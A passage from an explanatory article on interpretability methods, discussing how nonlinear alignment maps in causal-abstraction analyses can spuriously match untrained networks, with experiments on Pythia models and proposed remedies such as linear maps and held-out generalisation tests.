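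Their experiments go further than the theorem because they include networks that can't solve the task. In one experiment, a small network had to judge two pairs of vectors and decide whether the vectors were equal within both pairs or unequal within both. A nonlinear map reached more than 80 per cent accuracy on an untrained network, where guessing would give about 50 per cent. With linear maps, the match was clearly worse in the third layer of the trained network, but this difference disappeared with nonlinear maps. The choice of map can therefore affect conclusions about where the network computes something.

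In another experiment, Pythia language models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm being tested works out the order of the names and then picks the right one. With a nonlinear map, it matched randomly initialised models of every size with 100 per cent accuracy. In the 410-million-parameter model, simpler maps succeeded only later in training, and linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

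One option is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively appealing because the linear results follow the model's own performance more closely, but they say they can't justify the intuition formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may learn part of the task. The restriction would also miss anything the model stores in a nonlinear form, the same objection critics raised against linear probes.

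A better reply may be to require that the map work on inputs it wasn't trained on. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that a researcher can learn it from limited data. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the learned map failed on the new names. Such a test would have shown that the apparent success on random networks fell short of a general algorithm. But a map could still learn a general rule by itself, just as a probe can. Other researchers have applied Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to these maps for the same reason.

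The theorem doesn't undermine the main interventions on the tree model, the chains of facts or the logic puzzles, because those experiments swap hidden states or head outputs directly and have no trained map that could learn the task. However, a direct swap can't separate two pieces of information stored in the same vector. Causal scrubbing reduces this problem by using trees that share only the node in question, and Yao and colleagues similarly choose questions that differ at only one hop.
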